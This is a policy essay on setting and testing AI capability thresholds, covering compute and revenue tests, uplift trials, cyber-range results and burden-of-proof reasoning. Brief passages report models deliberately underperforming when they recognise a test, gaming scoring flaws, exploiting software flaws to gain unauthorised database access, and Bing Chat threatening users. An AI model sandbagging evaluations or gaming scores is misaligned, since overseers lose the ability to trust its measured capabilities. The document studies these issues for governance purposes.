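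DeepSeek-R1 shows how a compute threshold can separate two similar models. In the same article, Epoch AI estimates that R1's training used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the EU threshold. OpenAI's o1, which R1 nearly matched on some benchmarks, has a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times the threshold.

Specialized models create a different kind of gap. A model trained on biological sequences may be dangerous in its field even if it uses little computation and is useless for anything else. The revoked US order set a separate threshold for such models, at a thousandth of the general one. Cohere warned that a developer could escape the lower threshold by keeping the share of biological data small. Any special threshold requires a definition of the models it covers, and developers can design around that definition.

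### Other coverage tests

Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a criterion that fits the rule's purpose. A rule meant to spare start-ups can use company size, a rule against misuse can use test results for the relevant ability, and a rule about disruption from widespread use can use the number of users. They also want lawmakers to be able to change the metric as well as the threshold value.

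Revenue is easy to verify, but it is a better measure of whether a company can afford to comply than of how dangerous its models are. Bommasani and colleagues caution against ordinary measures of company size, because a small company such as DeepSeek can build an influential model, while a large company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. Combining revenue with a compute threshold, as California and New York do, excludes the large company that is only experimenting, because it doesn't train a large enough model. The combined rule still misses a small company that builds a dangerous model.

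Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 partly closes this gap by also covering companies that spend heavily on research before they have much to sell. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 used a threshold of $100 million in training costs. But chips have been getting cheaper, so the amount of computation a fixed sum buys has roughly doubled every two years. A fixed cost threshold therefore rises when measured in FLOP, which is the wrong direction for a rule about a fixed dangerous ability.

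A threshold based on the number of users suits harms that grow as more people depend on a model. The EU's Digital Services Act already singles out platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the EU's AI Act lets regulators consider whether a model has 10,000 registered business users. But nobody knows the number of users before release, and a developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download may never know it. The number is also a poor guide to weapons risk, because one determined user may be enough to cause the harm.

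Cohere suggests covering models that score in the top percentiles on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. The cutoff would move with the field, so lawmakers would need to revise it less often. But models soon reach the top of a benchmark, which then no longer distinguishes between them, and a developer near the cutoff has a reason to score badly deliberately. A percentile also covers a fixed share of models however dangerous they are, so the rule would cover only the top few even if every model in the ranking could help a novice build a weapon.

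A rule can avoid fixed shares by covering models according to how far they trail the leader. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier AI if it is at most a year behind the best system on a wide range of benchmarks. This definition is based on what systems can do, so it would cover a cheaply trained model that performs well. It would also cover the best models with downloadable weights, which, according to Epoch AI, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

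The authors acknowledge that very few systems would be in scope if progress slowed, and that a specialized biological model might never be, so they suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks. They also note that companies find compute, revenue and spending tests more predictable. A developer can calculate its own training computation, but its distance from the leader depends on what its rivals release. That distance can also change quickly. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivaled leading American models on key benchmarks.

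A more basic problem with using a one-year lag to decide who has safety duties is that a model that could help someone make a weapon when it was released can still do so two years later, when it may no longer be covered because other models have improved. The definition works better for choosing which companies to audit first than for deciding when a model no longer needs safeguards.

### Whether a crude filter is good enough

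The best-known critic of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab and set out her case in a 2024 essay. Cohere draws on that essay in a paper arguing that more computation does not reliably make a model more capable, and that greater capability does not reliably make it more dangerous. Cohere compares using compute thresholds to judging electrical danger by wattage, regardless of whether the current runs through a refrigerator or a dangling live wire.

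The second objection is stronger than the first. Cohere supports the first with examples of small models beating much larger ones, such as an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 outperforming the 180-billion-parameter Falcon. But these examples compare models by parameters alone, while the formula above multiplies parameters by tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters uses as much computation as one with 80 billion if it trains on ten times as many tokens. The examples also come from different generations of models, so they partly show that training became more efficient, which defenders of compute thresholds accept.

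Heim and Koessler concede the second objection and call computation a "very crude proxy" for risk. They reply that a crude measure is acceptable if little depends on it. Crossing a compute threshold should lead to notification, testing and a few precautions that the developer can later drop, while any lasting safeguards should depend on the test results. They argue that Hooker overlooks this use of compute as a first check and misdescribes the laws that already include compute thresholds. U.S. environmental regulators similarly check first whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and carry out a full risk assessment only if it does.

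In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish between rules that limit what developers may do with a system and rules about how they do it, such as a duty to register large models. They accept that banning some uses would require careful cost-benefit analysis. But if a registration rule covers the wrong company, the company does some unnecessary paperwork and the government learns more about who is building what. They add that cost and compute may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

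This defense works only for harmless models that a rule covers unnecessarily, which a later capability test can release from further duties. If the rule misses a dangerous model, its developer never has to run the test that could reveal the danger. If mistaken coverage really is such a small burden, it makes sense to set the threshold low and keep the first duties light. California and New York have instead set thresholds ten times as high as the EU's.

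The EU has a partial remedy. Its regulators can consider other criteria, including benchmark results and number of users, and a scientific panel can alert them to risky models below the threshold. But the panel needs evidence, and for a model below the threshold, that evidence has to come from voluntary testing.

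## Testing whether a model has crossed a threshold

Testers can rarely check directly whether a model has a dangerous ability, so they gather indirect evidence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biological safety advises developers to combine several kinds of evidence, because a single result is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Forum concedes that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

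A developer usually starts with automated tests, which are cheap, then brings in experts, and then runs trials with volunteers. It compares the results with an early-warning line, a test result set below the real threshold to leave time to act, and then writes down its judgment.

### Automated tests and red-teaming

A developer can rerun automated tests on every version of a model. The simplest are sets of questions with known answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites one on virology troubleshooting in which the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists. Such a score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that a novice could use that knowledge.

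Cyber tests come closer to the real act, because testers can let a model attack a computer they own and check whether it got in. Many of these exercises test one skill at a time. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the institute's expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

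A real intrusion involves dozens of such steps, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Failures are harder to interpret. According to The Decoder, a model may fail because it lacks hacking skill or only because it can't keep a plan going through a long attack.

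In red-teaming, experts play the attacker, question the model at length and judge how useful its answers would be to a real one. The Frontier Model Forum considers this well suited to testing whether a model can come up with ideas for biological threats, a task with no answer key. But few people have the expertise, and the result depends on which experts the developer chooses.

### Trials with a control group

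An uplift trial compares people who have the model with similar people who don't. It is the only one of these methods that measures uplift directly. Two trials with models from about mid-2025 produced very different results.

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between using AI models and using the internet alone. The other 47, who could program, each worked under only one of these conditions. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with the models as without them, with a plausible range from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

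The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which found no significant difference in how many novices completed the core sequence, was much closer to real work. Participants received goals but no instructions for reaching them, and an inventory that included materials they didn't need. The models ran without safety classifiers. They seemed to help most with growing cells, a task that 68.8% of the AI group completed, compared with 55.3% of the others. The AI group also finished it about six days sooner. On molecular cloning, which involves choosing and assembling pieces of DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

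Models made novices about four times as accurate in a trial of screen-based tasks, but in a laboratory trial they improved novices' success at a typical task by a factor of perhaps 1.4. The trials used different people and tasks, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, a developer that relied only on screen-based tests would probably overestimate what novices could do in a laboratory with a model's help. The laboratory result will go out of date sooner, because newer models may no longer make the mistakes with DNA sequences that held participants back.

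Trials like this are also slow. The laboratory work took 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and the paper appeared six months after they ended. A developer that releases a model every few months can't run one for each release, so it has to extrapolate from trials of older models.

### Getting the most out of the model

How well a model performs in testing depends heavily on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and lets it work through a task step by step. The consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos succeeded. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that a cheap scaffold then closed the gap. A tester who stopped after the first round would have concluded that the other 17 models couldn't break in.

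METR separates elicitation from measurement. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testers first try a model on a small practice set of tasks, choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the main set, with six attempts at each task. Keeping the sets separate prevents testers from tuning the scaffold to the tasks they use to measure the model. The whole process takes at least one or two weeks.

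Human users can also get less out of a model than it is capable of giving. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often scored higher than novices who were using them. If a threshold concerns novices, the trial should measure their results with whatever difficulty they have using the model. But a determined attacker could practice for months, and would then get more help from the model than the novices in the trial did.

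### Two ways to be wrong

A developer can fail to detect that a model has crossed a threshold and release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs. It can also wrongly conclude that a model has crossed one, and so delay a harmless model or block legitimate users. Lowering the early-warning line makes the first error less likely and the second more likely.

Testers can show that a model has an ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one, because one genuine success proves the ability but a few failures don't rule it out. A model that can break into a network in one attempt out of twenty will fail twelve attempts in a row 54% of the time, so a tester who stops at twelve will probably miss the ability. An attacker who makes fifty attempts with the same model has a 92% chance of getting in at least once. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, a tester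 would need about 300 attempts without a success, and the conclusion would hold only for that network and that scaffold.

Uplift trials have the same weakness. If 5% of novices succeed without a model and 10% succeed with it, a trial needs about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. That is more than five times as many as the laboratory trial had.

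Because of this asymmetry, the burden of proof matters a great deal. Weak tests lead to missed crossings if safeguards are required only once tests have shown a dangerous ability, and to false alarms if safeguards are required unless the developer can rule the ability out. Anthropic applied the second rule to Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI used similar wording about Astra in August 2026. The second rule gives developers a reason to improve their tests, since better tests may let them avoid unnecessary safeguards, while under the first rule, poor testing reduces the safeguards a developer has to put in place.

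### The UK test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

A later AISI test gave a clear positive result. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes its hardest cyber range so far. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. AISI gave it much stronger security than The Last Ones and did not deliberately include a way in.

In the test described in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), each model started with a machine that could reach the network but no login for the company's systems. It had to obtain the scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research division, which would give it control of the Windows computers there. AISI told the model its goal but nothing about how to reach it.

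| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

An infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Twelve successes out of twelve imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. At $168 a run, fifty attempts cost $8,400, so a criminal might find it worth paying for a model that succeeded only one time in twenty.

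Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack on a well-run company:

- OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the result says nothing about how well they protect the public version.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security staff or AI system responded to the intrusion.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
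- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onward.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer ones.

Other conditions may have made the test harder. No person steered the models, and AISI thinks that human help, better scaffolds or larger budgets could improve the results. The range also had no real users and no neglected old systems, which often give attackers an easy way in.

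Success on one simulated network can't show that a model can exploit unknown flaws in many real critical systems. That ability is one way to meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber. The security testing company Irregular came closer to testing it by using real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, Elite.

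The other way to meet the threshold is to carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal, and Zero Energy tests something very similar. The models had only a goal, and AISI saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools. That is evidence for rating both models Critical. The main doubt is whether an unmonitored network with a misconfigured router counts as hardened. A rerun with the router fixed and defenders present would resolve much of that doubt. OpenAI had already said in September that Astra met the threshold, so the test mostly added outside evidence for that judgment.

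### How far below the threshold to set the line

Developers test at intervals, so one model may be safely below a threshold at one test and its successor above it by the next. The early-warning line must be lower when capabilities grow faster. The best-known measure of that growth is METR's time horizon.

METR pays skilled people to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve passes 50%. The horizon measures difficulty by how long the tasks take people, and the model usually finishes much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at around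 a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and have reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that rate, the horizon grows over m months by a factor of

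2^(m / 3.6),

which is 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six. Suppose a developer tests every six months and finds a model just below the line. By the next test, the horizon could be 3.2 times as long. To be sure of catching the crossing, the developer must set the line at 1/3.2 of the threshold, or about a third. For a hypothetical threshold of 40 hours, the line would be between 12 and 13 hours.

The table shows how high the line can safely be set, as a share of the threshold, for three growth rates. The slower two are AISI's estimates for cyber tasks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and lowered it to 4.7 months in February 2026.

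| Doubling time | Test every 3 months | Test every 6 months | Test every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 56% | 31% | 10% |
| 4.7 months | 64% | 41% | 17% |
| 8 months | 77% | 59% | 35% |

A developer that trusted the 8-month estimate and tested twice a year would have set its line at 59% of the threshold. If ability doubled every 4.7 months instead, a model just under that line would have been followed six months later by one at 144% of the threshold. METR (2026) also revised its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131 when it moved to a larger set of tasks in January, although the models had not changed.

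The calculation also assumes that safeguards are ready the moment the developer needs them. If they take three months to build, the line has to allow for nine months of growth, which puts it at 18% of the threshold.

Growth is also less smooth than the formula predicts. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 appeared two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five. That is a 2.4-fold increase, compared with the 1.6-fold increase the formula predicts for that period. The new estimate was very uncertain, but a developer should still test each new model when it appears, as well as testing on fixed dates.

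*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This error cancels out if the developer defines both the line and the threshold by METR's measurements. If the developer instead derived the threshold from a harm and expressed it in true hours of human work, the six-month line would have to drop from 31% to 14% to allow for the error.

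The assumption most likely to fail is that a dangerous ability grows in step with the length of software tasks a model can complete. The ability to help someone grow a virus might not. Even in hacking, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy, while the two Astra models passed every run they completed. A warning line set at a third of the success rate would have given no warning, because the rate jumped from zero to 100%. Testers can sometimes detect progress earlier by giving partial credit, as AISI did on The Last Ones when it found that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

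### Why tests run out

A saturated benchmark, which models have almost entirely solved, can't measure how far a model's ability exceeds the benchmark's hardest tasks. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the task set it used in early 2026, because few of those tasks were still too hard for the latest models. The plausible range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is too wide to determine whether the model had crossed a threshold set at, for example, 40 hours.

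New tests take time to build, and the harder they are, the longer it takes to measure how people perform on them. If a task takes a person 100 hours, METR needs 300 hours of work to get three timings, and more because some people will fail. AI doesn't yet solve this problem. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

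A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, or do worse than it could, so a low score may understate its ability. Testers can make their tests look more like ordinary use, train the model further on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps, and read its work for signs that it held back. None of these checks is conclusive. Models also sometimes raise their scores by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, which can cause a false alarm. METR has people review suspicious runs and correct the scores.

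Finally, test tasks are tidier than real ones. METR's are self-contained and can be marked by a computer. The models it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the work as a whole rather than marking it automatically. This suggests that tests overstate what models can do in practice. But tests may also understate what attackers can do with them, because most leave out attackers' ability to combine several models, step in when one gets stuck and try again as often as they can afford. A developer can't correct for this by lowering every score by a fixed amount, because it doesn't know which effect is larger.

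### The written judgment

The developer then has to decide from this evidence whether the model has crossed the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the vague wording of thresholds makes it hard to compare one company's findings with another's. Even people with full access may disagree about what the evidence shows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured research speed and found that much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

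A written judgment is easier to check when the developer states how likely the tests were to detect the ability if the model had it. For example, a report that a model failed all twelve runs is less reassuring if the developer adds that a model with a one-in-twenty chance of success on each run would fail all twelve more often than not.

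## Setting thresholds before the evidence is complete

Companies and governments have to set thresholds while researchers still disagree about what the tests show. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the evidence dilemma. Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026) describes the dilemma in nearly the same terms and attributes it to how fast AI changes.

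Both mistakes have precedents. The first U.S. rule on cigarettes, in 1966, required only a one-line warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for that line instead of something stronger, and Bommasani and colleagues note in the California report that weak federal rules then overrode states that wanted stronger ones. The internet is an example of acting too late. Computer scientists were writing about poor security by 1976, but the network's early designers had built it for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant only to count the connected machines, and it compromised 5–10% of them within a day. The weaknesses it exposed remained years later, after the internet had become a commercial network.

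Bengio and colleagues attribute the dilemma to gaps in the science and to developers withholding much of what they know. Only research can fill the gaps, but governments can order developers to share what they know. Much of the debate over evidence is about whether governments should do so before anyone has proved harm.

### Evidence-based and evidence-seeking policy

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, he said the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". That year, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and sixteen co-authors published a program for evidence-based AI policy. They called for a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. They also proposed a taxonomy of AI risks, research on how much AI adds to each one, a taxonomy of possible policies, and a blueprint matching policies to conditions.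 The blueprint would resemble a set of if-then commitments for governments. Casper and colleagues quote and criticize the program.

In the 2025 California report, which develops these ideas, Bommasani and colleagues count simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as observed harms. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. They advise policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds beyond that of search engines and other older tools. They also want laws that produce evidence through company disclosures, legal protection for outside testers and whistleblowers, and reporting of harmful incidents.

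Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is skewed, so a policy that relies on it will neglect some dangers. Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problems without publishing a report on the causes. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. They can easily catch a model making openly hostile remarks about a group, but subtler bias in its word associations is harder to detect and has persisted in models trained not to make such remarks.

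A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it was destroyed on its tenth. A vehicle with a one-in-ten chance of failure on each flight would complete nine in a row 39% of the time, so those successes were weak evidence of safety.

Their last complaint is about financial ties to industry. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the top 20 contributors of papers to NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, in 2023. The 2024 program had seventeen authors, five of whom had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. A reader deciding how far to trust a call for more evidence would want to know about these ties, though they don't show that the program is wrong.

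The skew can also make AI look more dangerous than it is. Screen-based biology tests, for example, probably overstate the help a novice would get in a laboratory. Casper and colleagues make a good case that the evidence is unreliable, but a weaker case that its errors mainly favor the industry.

The two groups largely agree on practical measures. Casper and colleagues list fifteen evidence-seeking policies, including model registration, outside risk assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Many of the fifteen also appear in the California report. In February 2025 Casper and colleagues judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine of them, while Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States had each fully adopted only one, a government AI institute. They also accept that limited understanding can justify postponing rules about what developers may do with their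 systems, which is close to demanding strong evidence only for highly committal policy.

The main disagreement is over what to do about costly rules if good evidence never arrives. A capability threshold requires a company to test for an ability and report the result, and to withhold a model that might have crossed the threshold. Testing and reporting are fairly cheap, and Casper and colleagues give good reasons to require them now. Withholding a model can mean losing a product, and the case for gathering evidence doesn't settle whether a company should do so while the evidence is incomplete.

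### When to hold back

Suppose that going ahead with a model brings a benefit B, and that with probability p it leads to a catastrophe with a loss L. Going ahead is then worth B − pL on average, and holding back is worth 0. The developer should hold back when

pL > B, or equivalently p > B / L.

If the loss would be a thousand times the benefit, the developer should hold back when the probability is above 0.1%.

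Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI aren't meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate them. The rule requires a little less, since the developer only has to judge whether p is above or below B / L. Often even that is unclear, and the developer has to average over the possibilities.

As a hypothetical example, let B be 1 and L be 1,000. There is an 80% chance that the model is fairly safe, with p at 0.01%, and a 20% chance that it is dangerous, with p at 1%. The average probability of catastrophe is

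0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.00208.

Going ahead without knowing whether the model is dangerous therefore has an expected value of 1 − 2.08 = −1.08, which is worse than holding back, even though the model is probably safe. The unlikely dangerous case accounts for 96% of the expected loss.

Now suppose a test can reveal which kind of model it is. The developer releases a safe model, which is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and holds back a dangerous one, which is worth 0. Testing first is worth

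0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.72,

before subtracting the cost of the test and the delay. If the delay used up a quarter of the benefit, 0.52 would remain, and the test would still be worthwhile at any price below that.

The table shows how the result changes with the chance that the model is dangerous. The last column is the gain from testing compared with the better of the two choices available without a test.

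| Chance the model is dangerous | Go ahead blind | Hold back | Test first | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 0.41 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| 20% | −1.08 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 50% | −4.05 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Without a test, holding back is the better choice once the chance of danger passes one in eleven, or about 9%. Someone who puts the chance at 5% would release the model and someone who puts it at 50% would not, yet both should value the test at 0.45. Evidence-seeking rules can therefore appeal to people who disagree about the risk, the same political advantage that Karnofsky saw in if-then commitments. But someone who puts the chance at 1% would value the test at only 0.09, and would reasonably object to a burdensome one.

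Real tests also make mistakes. If a test never raises a false alarm but misses a dangerous model with probability m, its value in the main example falls to 0.72 − 1.8m, which reaches zero when m is 40%. A dangerous model that succeeds at the tested task one time in twenty would fail all twelve attempts in a twelve-attempt test more than half the time. Because that miss rate is above 40%, the developer should hold back even after a clean result, so the test is worthless. Eighteen attempts would barely make it useful, and fifty would raise its value to 0.58.

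The rule sets the value of holding back at zero, which leaves out what competitors do. If a competitor will release a similar model anyway, holding back prevents less harm. Waiting may also only delay the benefit, in which case holding back sacrifices less than the rule implies. A company and the public may also put different values on B and L.

### How evidence reaches a decision

A burden of proof includes the duty to produce evidence and the risk of losing if the evidence is inconclusive. A law can assign the duty to one party and the risk to another.

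California's SB 53 passed in 2025, after the California report. According to *Trust but Verify*, the law is meant to ease the evidence dilemma by generating evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies can check their claims. Companies don't have to prove to the state that a model is safe before releasing it, so they can release one even if the evidence is inconclusive.

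Pesticide regulation puts both burdens on the manufacturer. A company generally can't sell a pesticide in the United States until regulators have reviewed studies of its toxicity, and regulators can reconsider their approval as the science changes. Conditional registrations and emergency exemptions help farmers keep access to products they need. Bommasani and colleagues present this system as a success, but the comparison with AI is imperfect because toxicologists have established methods for testing chemicals, while AI evaluators are still developing theirs.

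Checking what companies disclose requires experts who don't depend on those companies. Bommasani and colleagues cite oil companies as a warning, since ExxonMobil's own researchers forecast global warming fairly accurately while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Independent experts on frontier AI are hard to keep. *Trust but Verify* had a writer who has since moved to Anthropic and an adviser who has since moved to OpenAI.

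#### Disclosure and incident reports

Without a legal duty, companies have disclosed little. A 2024 index cited in the California report scored fourteen major developers on transparency. They averaged 47% for information about risks, 31% for how they reduce those risks, and 15% for the effects of their models once in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of points on which AI researchers broadly agree, asks policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers to generate evidence for research.

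A disclosure rule can backfire if it covers only what a company already knows. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw could later help someone sue them. A company that follows such advice has a reason not to look for dangers, or at least not to write them down. Disclosure rules therefore work better when companies also have a duty to test for dangers.

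Incident reports provide evidence from actual use. Designers of a reporting system have to decide which events count, who must report them and who sees the reports. In U.S. aviation, NASA runs a confidential system so that people can report safety problems with less fear of the consequences. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development tracks AI incidents in the news. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) treats such coverage as an early warning rather than a measure of harm, because press attention varies widely between topics and over time.

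If a government acts only after incidents, people who want a limit have to wait for harm to prove their case. That can work for frequent, small harms such as fraud, but it works badly for rare catastrophes, because a year without one is very weak evidence of safety. If the probabilities in the worked example apply to one year, a year without a catastrophe lowers the chance that the model is the dangerous kind only from 20% to 19.8%. Near misses are much more informative. *Trust but Verify* notes that models have now exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases, and it treats this as evidence that once-hypothetical risks have become real.

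#### Expert panels

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesizing it, and forming a consensus. The International AI Safety Report is a synthesis, and its 2026 edition makes no policy recommendations. That edition drew on more than 100 experts and had an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations. When Bommasani wrote the paper, he knew of no established body whose job was to find out what AI scientists could agree on about policy.

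His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its authors reach agreement through repeated discussion rather than votes, express uncertainty in words tied to numerical ranges, and record dissent. The panel has produced six main reports in 37 years, about one every six years. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the length of tasks AI can handle would double more than sixteen times in five years. An AI panel would need to work far faster, probably on much narrower questions.

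Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS take on the job. He acknowledges that the conference depends heavily on industry funding and that industry is prominent in its leadership, but he thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage the problem. Casper and colleagues use the same conference as an example of how much industry shapes research.

A panel that only advises places no burden of proof on anyone, but if a government promises to act only once the panel agrees, the burden falls on those who want a limit. A determined minority can then block the limit by continuing to disagree. The government could avoid this by asking the panel for a range of probabilities and deciding in advance how to respond to each possible answer.

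#### Public comments

U.S. agencies generally have to invite and consider public comments before they issue a rule. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined what evidence these comments supply. They collected 13,698 submissions on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, removed very short and duplicate ones, and used language models to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

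The table shows how many sources each group cited compared with businesses, for comments of the same length.

| Commenter | Citations relative to businesses |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 |
| Civil society groups | 2.32 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 |
| Trade associations | 1.67 |
| Businesses | 1.00 |
| Individuals | 0.62 |

The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues conclude that businesses aren't using public comments alone to overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. They also think that citing so little evidence conflicts with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy.

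The finding is a limited criticism of businesses, because a count of citations doesn't measure the quality of the evidence, and a company's most useful knowledge may be in unpublished test results. Trade associations also speak for businesses, and they cited legal sources more than three times as often as their members did. Companies can also influence policy through lobbying and testimony, which the study did not cover.

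Much of the research commenters cited was very new. Preprints, which researchers post before peer review, made up 41.9% of citations to research articles. Some organizations also relied heavily on their own work, and 38 of them accounted for 55% of all self-citations. These 38 included universities, civil society groups and businesses, so a regulator can't judge whether evidence is independent just by the type of organization that supplied it.

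In rulemaking, the burden falls mainly on the agency, which has to consider objections and build a record that can survive a court challenge. Leaving an existing rule unchanged usually takes much less work. Tran and colleagues can't say whether the evidence changed any decisions, partly because many of the proposals haven't led to a rule. They cite a separate study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of the times agencies referred to comments, they made no related change to the binding text.

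### When the evidence stays inconclusive

In the worked example, a developer that must prove safety and can't withholds the model, and the result is 0. If the government must prove danger instead and can't, the developer releases the model, and the expected result is −1.08. But if the chance of danger is only 5%, making the developer prove safety gives up an expected benefit of 0.41. The burden of proof should therefore depend on how plausible the danger is before testing, and should fall on the developer once the chance exceeds about 9%. That threshold would change with a different ratio of loss to benefit.

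A developer can also release the model with safeguards. If safeguards prevent 90% of the expected loss in the main example, the loss falls from 2.08 to 0.21, and releasing the model without knowing which kind it is is worth 0.79 before the cost of the safeguards, slightly more than the 0.72 from a perfect test. Anthropic made a similar choice with Claude Opus 4, and Bengio and colleagues report that at least one other company did the same in 2025.

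In this example, release is better than holding back only if the safeguards prevent at least 52% of the expected loss, and more once their own cost is included. A developer that relies on them therefore has to show that they would stop most of the harm, including harm from people trying to get around them, but it no longer has to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

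## How disagreement over aims and means affects thresholds

The hold rule in the last section gives a single answer only if people agree on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit, and agree that holding a model back would prevent it. People often disagree about both. A dispute over a threshold can concern facts (how likely the harm is), aims (how much harm, delay or loss of national lead is acceptable) or means (which measure would work). Testing a model mostly provides evidence about the facts, so more testing may do nothing to settle disputes over aims or means.

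### What evidence can settle

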